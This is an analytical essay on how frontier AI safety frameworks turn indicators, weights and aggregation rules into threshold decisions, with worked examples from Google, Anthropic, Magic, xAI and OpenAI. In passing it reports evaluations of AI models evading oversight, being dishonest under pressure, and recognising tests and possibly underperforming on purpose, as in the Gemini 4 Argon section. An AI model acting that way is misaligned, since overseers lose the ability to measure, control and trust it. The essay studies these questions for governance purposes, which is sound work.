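# Indicators in frontier AI safety frameworks: open lists, missing weights and the judgement that fills the gap

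## What indicators, weights and thresholds are

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest frameworks in late 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a survey by the research organisation METR. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and describe its thresholds.

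Most frameworks cover a short list of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Someone has to decide whether a particular model has each of these capabilities, which can't be measured directly. The company has test scores, trials with volunteers, expert opinions and perhaps a survey of its own staff. The decision depends heavily on which of these the policy lists as evidence and what rules, if any, it includes for combining them.

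### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from a harm, such as a small group with modest resources carrying out a biological attack with a model's help. Analysts work out the main paths by which a model could contribute to that harm, which is called threat modelling. Google uses those paths to derive a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or another response. Google calls each threshold a "Critical Capability Level" and defines it as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause the severe harm. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the level when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale.

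Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Google runs "early warning evaluations", tests that target the scenarios from the threat modelling. Each result is an indicator, meaning an observable item that people take as evidence that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. The term is older than AI policy. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, defines an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure, derived from observed facts, that can reveal relative position in some area. Both staff surveys and benchmark scores fit this definition.

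Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. In its simplest form, this is a test score that triggers closer examination, and reaching it does not itself mean that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Expert assessments and other information can also count towards the alert. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. This assessment leads to a determination, the formal decision by a developer or an authority that a threshold is or is not met. If a model has reached the CBRN level, Google recommends a specified level of protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and requires a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before general release. If the model has reached no critical level, Google deems its risk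 acceptable without these measures. The determination therefore matters more than any other step, because the later steps never start if a developer wrongly decides that a threshold is not met.

Other developers take a similar if-then approach. They typically use two thresholds in sequence, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the model, with safeguards in place, is fit for release or further training. Developers use lists of indicators mostly to assess capability.

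Evidence can also support a rule-out, which is a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. The usual argument is that the model cannot help users past a bottleneck. If experts believe that novices cannot make a weapon because they lack laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill, then it falls short of the threshold however well it answers written questions. The argument depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that a model may fail the test for one bottleneck and still help in ways that nobody evaluated. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for smaller developers, an internal committee and an outside organisation make the final decision on what they can rule out. The developer must treat anything they cannot rule out as a reason to add safeguards or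 to halt.

As tests age, they become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. This makes it harder to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. For example, a model well above the threshold would probably get a near-perfect score on an easy biology quiz, but so would many models below it.

### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

Developers can base their thresholds on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold, which differ in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track the harm.

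A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used in training. It is easy to understand and measure, and models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms make it possible to build a dangerous model with less compute, so the threshold misses some small models that pose a risk, while also including large ones that do not. The Forum considers compute at best a first filter.

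A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It is more directly related to the hazard than a compute threshold is, but it may not account for how people would use the model after release. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts with a result it regards as intolerable and identifies the scenarios that would lead to it. Assessors then ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework uses this kind of threshold.

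A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have decades of data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. There is no comparable data or understanding for frontier AI. The Forum regards risk thresholds as the most direct of the four but hard to implement at present.

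Capability thresholds have become the most common kind, largely because they are a compromise between what developers can measure and what they care about. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks. But they are harder to check than compute thresholds. With a compute threshold, compute is the only indicator needed, so measuring it shows whether a model has crossed the threshold. A capability threshold such as "significantly helps a non-expert produce a biological weapon" is not a number, so developers need a list of indicators to judge whether a model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

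### What the writer of a list can leave open

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model reaches the core threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The paper lists five capabilities that may be strong indicators that a model has reached it: expert-level reasoning about possible threats, help with acquiring materials and equipment, help with design and formulation, help with release, and autonomous biological research. Assessors are to consider the five together, as "a constellation of factors". The Forum says it remains unclear exactly what combination of evidence is needed to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

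One design choice is whether the list is exhaustive or open. A decision-maker may use only the items on an exhaustive list, but may also consider other evidence if the list is open, or non-exhaustive. Words such as "including" or "factors such as" usually signal an open list. The Forum's list is open, since the Forum wants determinations to draw on multiple evaluations and sources of evidence and says only that its five capabilities may be informative.

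The other choice is how much each item counts. People use "unweighted" in two senses. Sometimes they mean equally weighted, as in the Human Development Index. As the OECD handbook points out, equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'", and two people with the same data and the same formula will get the same total. A strictly unweighted list does not say how much each item counts. The Forum's five capabilities are unweighted in this sense, so two people with the same data may reach opposite conclusions without either making an error that anyone could point to.

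Stating weights does not remove judgement. *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how three groups of experts split 100 points among the parts of an index of cultural cities. They gave "creative economy" 35, 30 and 40 points, an average of 35, but its final weight was 40. Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence. When Kovacic gives each of the three parts of the European Skills Index a weight of one third, two correlate with the total at about 0.8 and the third at only 0.64. But in both cases an outsider can see the weights, dispute them and recalculate the index. The OECD accepts the lack of an objective way to set weights as long as the whole process is transparent.

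The cut-off for each item can be vague too. All the biosafety thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed depend on whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift (extra help), and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what that means. The baseline for measuring uplift also varied. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. The same model could therefore meet one developer's threshold but not another's.

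### Five scores and their verdicts

A small invented example shows how much hangs on these choices. Suppose a developer has five indicators for a biological threshold, each scored from 0 to 1, each with a cut-off of 0.5:

- a written knowledge test, 0.9
- a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help, 0.2
- troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, 0.6
- help with acquiring materials, 0.4
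- ratings by experts who probed the model, 0.7

The developer needs an aggregation rule, which is a stated way of combining several indicators into one verdict. The rule could require that any one indicator is met, that all are met, that a minimum number are met, or that their weighted sum reaches a set level.

| Aggregation rule | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any one item reaches 0.5 | three do | crossed |
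| All items reach 0.5 | two do not | not crossed |
| At least three items reach 0.5 | three do | crossed |
| Mean with equal weights reaches 0.5 | 2.8 ÷ 5 = 0.56 | crossed |
| Mean with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 reaches 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.42 | not crossed |

Each of these rules has a rationale. "Any one" is the cautious choice, and METR uses it in its template, where a model that fails to score below even one of the listed benchmark figures triggers the stricter measures. "All" follows the logic of bottlenecks: if an attacker needs every one of these abilities, a failure in the laboratory trial is enough for a rule-out. The unequal weights put 0.7 of the total on laboratory work and materials, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's caution that information alone may not get anyone past those practical obstacles. Researchers who measure poverty face the same problem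 when they decide who counts as poor. *Counting Approaches*, a text on their methods, calls "any one" the "union" and "all" the "intersection". In practice, these researchers mostly use the union or some count in between, and rarely the intersection.

Even with equal weights, the developer must choose how to average the scores. An ordinary mean lets a high score make up for a low one at a constant rate. Low scores reduce a geometric mean more, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. Here it is 0.497, just below the threshold. Overlap between items also matters, because the OECD warns that two indicators of the same thing give it double weight. If the knowledge test and the expert ratings both mostly reflect what the model has memorised, and the developer merges them into one item scored at 0.8, the ordinary mean drops from 0.56 to exactly 0.5.

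A framework that states no weights leaves even more room for choice, because a weighted mean can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest scores, here 0.2 and 0.9. So if at least one indicator scores below the cut-off and at least one above it, some weights give "crossed" and others give "not crossed". A list without stated weights settles the matter only if all the indicators fall on the same side of the cut-off.

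If the list is open, a sixth item can change the verdict. If an outside laboratory repeats the novice trial with other volunteers and the result is 0.1, the equally weighted mean falls from 0.56 to 0.48 and the verdict changes to "not crossed". The sixth item could instead be a customer's report that junior staff did expert-level work with the model, which the assessors score at 0.9. Those who used unequal weights and reached 0.42 must then choose a weight for the new item and shrink the others in proportion. A weight of one sixth or more brings the total to at least 0.5, which is "crossed". The count rule also becomes ambiguous, because three items out of six satisfy "at least three" but are not a majority, whereas with five items the two phrasings meant the same thing.

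Both new items are relevant, but a decision-maker with an exhaustive list would have to ignore them. An open list lets the decision-maker use them and, after seeing the first five scores, decide whether and where to look for a sixth. The extra evidence often won't be a number, so the decision-maker has to use holistic judgement, which means reaching a verdict by considering all the evidence together without a fixed aggregation rule.

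### Rules, principles and the trade between them

Lawyers describe this contrast as one between rules and principles, and legal theorists have long argued about it. The drafters of a rule fix in advance what triggers a duty, as in "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", while the drafters of a principle state the aim and leave its application to judgement, as in "drive at a speed that suits the conditions". A police officer with a radar gun can enforce the speed limit without knowing anything about the road. But the limit is too high in fog, when a driver doing 49 still complies with it.

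AI developers have written both rules and principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's policy as of November 2025 had a rule for biological and chemical risk that its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Google's standard for release is the principle that the remaining risk must be "acceptable" given several considerations, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still immature.

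Microsoft has a point, because a fixed list covers only what its authors thought of, and models acquire abilities that no one listed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that gains the ability to operate a computer or reason at length but looks weaker than its predecessors on traditional benchmarks. A developer that applied those benchmarks as a rule would pass the model, while an assessor with discretion could consider what the new ability changes.

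Rules are useful because other people can predict and check the result. A regulator, rival or employee who has the scores and the aggregation rule can work out what the developer should have decided. Outsiders may not have the scores, though. xAI, for example, measures its answer rate on an internal benchmark. Even so, a missed threshold gives them something specific to ask about. Under holistic judgement, they can ask whether the assessors considered everything, but the assessors can nearly always reply that they did. Psychologists have studied how consistently people weigh evidence without a formula.

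Gaming an indicator means changing its value or definition without changing the thing it is meant to indicate. This is a risk with both fixed scores and open lists. A fixed score gives people a target, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. An open list has no single number to aim at, but the developer who would like a particular answer is often the one who chooses which evidence to admit and how much weight to give it.

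The hypothesis to test is that fixed rules make decisions predictable and checkable but don't cover unforeseen situations, while people using judgement can adapt to those situations but their decisions are hard for anyone else to check. If that is right, outsiders should be able to reproduce decisions under fixed rules from the published evidence, and those decisions should go wrong mainly when something new arises. Open, unweighted lists should lead to better decisions in new situations, but two competent people with the same evidence should sometimes disagree, with no way to settle who is right.

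## Test scores as triggers and alarms in four company policies

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, had a rule that anyone with the test scores could have applied. According to *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compared the policy with British government guidance, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights better, take strong measures against misuse and have experts probe it intensively.

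For autonomy, Anthropic wrote a list of tasks and counted how many a model passed. In the version it applied to Claude 3 in 2024, a model reached the threshold by "passing 50% or more of the tasks described below". A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts.

### Counting tasks

This list was exhaustive, because only the tasks it described could add to the count. The tasks had equal weights, since each pass added one to the count however difficult or dangerous the task was. The aggregation rule had two cut-offs, one for the attempts at each task and one for the whole list.

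Suppose there are ten tasks and each model gets ten attempts at each.

| Model | Results | Tasks passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one success on each of five tasks, none on the rest | 5 of 10 | crossed |
| B | ten successes on each of four tasks, none on the rest | 4 of 10 | not crossed |

Model A crosses the threshold with 5 successes in 100 attempts, while model B stays below it with 40. This may be reasonable, because an AI system acting on its own might need many different skills and be able to retry after most failures. A model that occasionally succeeds at many tasks could therefore be more worrying than one that reliably succeeds at a few. Someone who cares more about reliability would want the opposite result. Anthropic chose between these views when it set the cut-offs.

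The choice of tasks matters as much. If Anthropic had added two tasks that neither model could do, model A would have passed 5 of 12, or 42%, and would not have crossed the line. Luck also affects the results when there are only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on average has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is enough for a pass. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten.

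Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that the 50% figure is difficult to express as "societal risk". In other industries, this term refers to the risk of single events that kill many people, and there are limits on how often such events may be expected to happen. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, which was also Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, a survey they cite found that the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. They tentatively suggested that Anthropic put its ASL-4 threshold in that range and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

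Counting the tasks a model passed was easy. But to compare a threshold of half the tasks with such a limit, Anthropic would have needed to know how likely a model with that score was to escape human control, and how likely an escaped model was to kill a thousand people. Nobody had data on either.

Defining the threshold by risk would still have required judgement. Anthropic tentatively set its ASL-4 threshold for misuse at the point where the risk from AI equals the risk without it. The reviewers cited research that puts the baseline risk of a catastrophic biological event at around 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times the loosest tolerance in the survey. Other studies give different baselines, so a company could choose the one that suited it.

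The reviewers also pointed out that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't establish the limit of what it can do. They wanted outsiders to verify individual test results from ASL-3 onwards, because anyone could redo Anthropic's sum but had to trust the company for the inputs. Anthropic later moved to different thresholds, and relied partly on surveys of its own staff to conclude that its models hadn't reached them.

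### A coding benchmark as a tripwire

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, used a single public benchmark as its trigger. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024), one of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, sets the threshold at 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of problems from programming contests. If a model scores above that at the end of a training run, Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before developing the model much further or releasing it to the public. If the tests aren't ready, Magic must halt development until they are.

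Magic uses the score on contest problems, which aren't dangerous to solve, only as an easily measured sign of general ability, much as regulators use training compute. A missed alarm is worse than a false one, which is a reason to set the threshold low. After a false alarm, the company has to do some work on tests it would probably need later anyway, but after a missed alarm, a dangerous model might get no dangerous-capability tests at all.

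A 50% score on LiveCodeBench also changes in meaning over time. The benchmark's maintainers date each problem so that testers can leave out any that a model may have seen in training. If the newer problems are harder, solving half of them is a higher standard than solving half of last year's. A company can also train its models towards a public test. Leading models from several companies had passed 50% by 2025, so the threshold no longer singles out unusually capable models, though it still works as a one-time reminder to build proper tests.

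Magic has a second trigger, based on private benchmarks that it runs on its own models and on the best publicly available ones. If a Magic model does significantly better than the public models, the same duties apply. These benchmarks can pick up skills that contest problems miss. But Magic keeps the thresholds private, so outsiders can't tell when a model has reached one.

### Limits on what a model answers

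xAI's numbers are about a model's behaviour. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI divided the risks under its Risk Management Framework into malicious use and loss of control. The framework, in its August 2025 version, had a numerical limit for each. For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK's testers ask a model what it believes, then put it under pressure to say something else, and count it as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief.

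A model that met both limits satisfied xAI's numerical criteria for release. It could answer at most 9 of 200 restricted queries, but it could be dishonest in 49% of MASK cases and still pass. It is hard to see why losing control of a model should become an unacceptable risk at 50% and not at 30%. Like Anthropic's figure, the 50% limit is precise, but nobody has linked it to a level of harm.

The limit on answers is easier to interpret, but it may give less protection than it seems to. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries. If each query had an independent 4% chance of an answer, a user who sent 20 queries would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

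The mix of queries also affects the result. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists the twelve categories of request in the company's standard refusal test, including child sexual abuse material, controlled drugs, ransomware and CBRN weapons. Suppose a company pooled 1,000 such queries, 40 of them about weapons. A model that answered all 40 and refused the rest would answer 4% of the queries and pass a limit of 1 in 20. xAI's separate limit for biological and chemical queries prevents this, but a similar problem could arise within that set if a few of the queries were much more dangerous than the others.

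Both limits apply to the model as xAI intends to release it. A model able to explain how to make a weapon would pass if it nearly always refused to do so. Google's critical levels, by contrast, describe what a model could do without safeguards. xAI has since replaced its policy with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports xAI's tests of behaviour under the same two headings and its separate assessment of the model's capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

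### Google's two stages

Under Google's policy, an alert prompts a closer assessment rather than settling whether a model has reached the critical level. Google sets the alert below that level because models improve between assessments, and it wants the alert to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment.

Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the two most recent treat alerts differently. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google defined alert thresholds for its early warning tests, except for AI research, where it could use information about its own progress instead of test scores. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google allows any alert threshold to draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". The first stage therefore now has an open list too, and someone who knows all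 the test scores can't tell from the framework whether an alert should go off.

Google also changed what can happen after an alert. Under version 3.0, if a model was still quite distant from the critical level, Google could add further assessments to flag when stronger safeguards were needed. Under version 3.1, if the model is distant and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold itself. This can be sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers isn't very informative. But the framework gives no figure for the old threshold or the new one, so outsiders can't tell whether Google changed it because it was out of date or because it had become inconvenient.

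The rule for retesting later versions of a model also leaves more to judgement than before. Version 3.0 called for a new risk assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google must believe the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A large jump in scores alone therefore no longer requires a full assessment.

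Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and the other covers "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use the details of its own situation. A model reaches the stealth level if, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so uncertainty counts towards crossing the threshold. For the CBRN levels, Google has to find that the model gives actual help.

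### From twelve solved challenges to "cannot rule out"

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new cybersecurity challenges. It solved 12.

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (the simplest) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 0 of 12 |

The researchers concluded that the model lacked the skills for real-world operations. The breakdown by difficulty supports this better than the total does. A model that solved only the 12 hard challenges would have the same total of 12 out of 50 but be much more alarming. The model was also unreliable, succeeding in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). Under Anthropic's old rule, 12 of 50 would have been well short of half, regardless of how difficult the challenges were.

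For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google relied more on qualitative evidence. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google ran three sets of questions on biology and weapons-related knowledge and also made a qualitative assessment. The model gave detailed technical information on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, continuing a trend of rising ability across Gemini models. But Google concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN threshold, because Google had found that no Gemini model consistently or completely got users through the key bottleneck stages.

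ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reports that two later models reached the cyber alert threshold, first Gemini 3 Pro and then, in early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google decided that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the critical level and kept its safeguards active. Both times, the alert prompted a closer look, as Google intended, and Google based its verdict on the wider assessment.

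Google reached a less definite conclusion about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September 2026. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, as well as the tracked level for stealth, according to the safety report summary that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

This is hard to fit into the framework, where duties depend on whether or not a model has reached a level. A model that might be approaching a level could be on either side of it. The stealth finding is even vaguer, because Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a level that is itself defined by what Google cannot rule out. Google DeepMind (2025) had described its process as one with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Google's public summary on Argon gives a level of concern and a list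 of safeguards, but a determination of whether a threshold was met is harder to find.

Google acted on the concern by first giving Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports. It planned to give them and its own teams a version without the cyber safeguards, and to release the model to paying customers and the public after strengthening its protections against cyber and CBRN misuse. This fits the framework, which lists the scale of a release among the factors that affect how much risk remains.

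Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also shows how much evidence the company now gathers beyond its own early warning tests. For CBRN alone, it has sections on threat modelling, further question sets, independent testing, and whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately did worse. That last section matters for any policy based on scores, because a model that deliberately does worse could stay below a threshold it is able to cross. Zvi writes that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models, and that it is unclear how much this affected the results.

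Google's critical level for AI research is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, compared with historical rates, as a result of using the model. No benchmark measures that directly, so Google has to look at its own research, and its staff have to decide how much acceleration is substantial. Google made what it calls a holistic assessment and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, although Argon and other systems had automated some components while people remained involved.

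### Evidence from outside the list

Suppose an independent tester finds that a model can break into a well-defended company network, a capability none of the four companies had thought to test. Their rules would treat the finding very differently.

| Policy | The line | What crossing it leads to | Effect of the outside finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | half of the listed tasks | stronger safeguards | none on the task count |
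| Magic | 50% on LiveCodeBench, or private thresholds | a full set of dangerous-capability tests | none on either trigger |
| xAI, August 2025 | 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, or half of MASK cases dishonest | the model fails the criteria for release | none on either rate |
| Google, version 3.1 | an alert, then a judgement about the critical level | closer assessment, then safeguards | can count at both stages, with no stated weight |

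Of the four companies, only Google has a built-in way to act on the finding. The others could still respond even though their policies don't require it, but their test scores wouldn't show any need to. This is least of a problem for Magic, which uses its score only to decide when to start a broader set of tests, and those could include network attacks.

An open list also allows evidence that makes a release easier. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' models can do and how well protected they are. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. That may be true of each single release, but if several developers reason this way, each can justify its release by citing the others, and the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. A competitor's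 carelessness would not change the result under a fixed limit such as xAI's.

Zvi sees the same trend towards holistic assessment at the other leading companies. He thinks it works if a developer has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if those in charge only want to look safe. He considers the three leading laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, though he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". He reached that view by reading hundreds of pages of evidence and agreeing with the conclusions. He could have checked Anthropic's old rule by counting task results in a table, though that would have covered only the tasks on the list.

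## Thresholds written as outcomes: OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta define their thresholds by what people could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself, rather than by test scores. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each threshold describes an ability that would make such harm more likely. OpenAI then uses test scores to help decide whether a particular model fits the description.

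### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: a plausible scenario in this area would reach the level of severe harm
- net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for instance with the tools of 2021
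- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right

The list is exhaustive, and a risk has to meet all five criteria. Three areas currently meet them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

Under an "all" rule, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low one on another. A nuclear weapon would do severe harm, but OpenAI says the subject can't be fully studied without classified information. It therefore made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", an area it investigates without setting thresholds, though it still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. A grave risk can thus get less formal attention than a smaller one because it is harder to test.

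OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the criteria, and now handles it through its usage policies. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### High and Critical

Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In a summary of the 2025 changes, OpenAI explained that a model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could open new routes.

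| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training enough help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

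"Hardened" systems are ones whose owners have added strong defences. Both Critical definitions have two parts joined by "or", so meeting either part is enough. The High definition for cybersecurity is looser, because OpenAI introduces its examples of automation with "including by", so other ways to remove a bottleneck could also count.

None of these four definitions includes a number. If a model breaks into two browsers and an operating system, someone has to decide whether three systems are "many". The Critical threshold for AI self-improvement does include a number. A model reaches this threshold if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", since the speed-up would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. The alternative condition, which OpenAI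 calls a "leading indicator", is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The framework includes an example of what the biology tests cover, but no scores or list of required tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, criticizes OpenAI for not discussing the details of its evaluations in the framework.

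The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders. The group can find that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a deep dive. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the list of evidence is open and unweighted. If a model stays below all the indicative thresholds, the group "may" clear it but doesn't have to.

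| Step | What OpenAI has fixed | What it has left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | A risk must meet all five criteria | Whether it meets each one |
| Defining Critical | In biology and cyber, either of two conditions is enough | The meaning of "many", "hardened" and "highly dangerous" |
| Testing | Covered models take automated tests with scores set in advance | Which tests, which scores and when to look deeper |
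| Determination | The advisory group reviews a written report | What other evidence to admit and how much each item counts |
| Response | High requires safeguards before release, Critical during development too | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The group only gives advice. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they name, appoints the group's members and chair, makes every final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

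Because so much is left to judgement, it matters who makes the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

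Fortune (2025) took this clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but it allows OpenAI only to weaken safeguards, not to remove them.

The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's restrictions achieve less once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. They would still burden legitimate users, some of whom might move to a less careful rival.

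But a second AI system can add to the danger even if it is safer than the first. Suppose a rival's safeguards let through 10% of misuse attempts and OpenAI's let through 1%. If the two are independent, an attacker who tries each system once has a 10.9% chance of success. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they let through 5%, they still let through only half as many attempts as the rival's, but the attacker's chance rises to 14.5%. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the answer, would decide whether that increase is "meaningful".

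The duty to announce the change is a real check, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped. But it may not cover every case, because when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

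### High as a precaution

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its biology tests at the time covered the information needed at five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it, including how to fix laboratory problems. The High label required stronger security and safeguards against misuse before the agent was released.

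OpenAI was still using this reasoning in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores behind another precautionary High rating in biology. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
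|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended questions on published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reported that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but on the unadjusted scores it exceeded two. The difference comes from the 60-question tacit knowledge test, where OpenAI counted 16 refusals as correct answers. This is a sensible precaution, since a refusal doesn't show ignorance, but Astra would not have exceeded that test's threshold without it.

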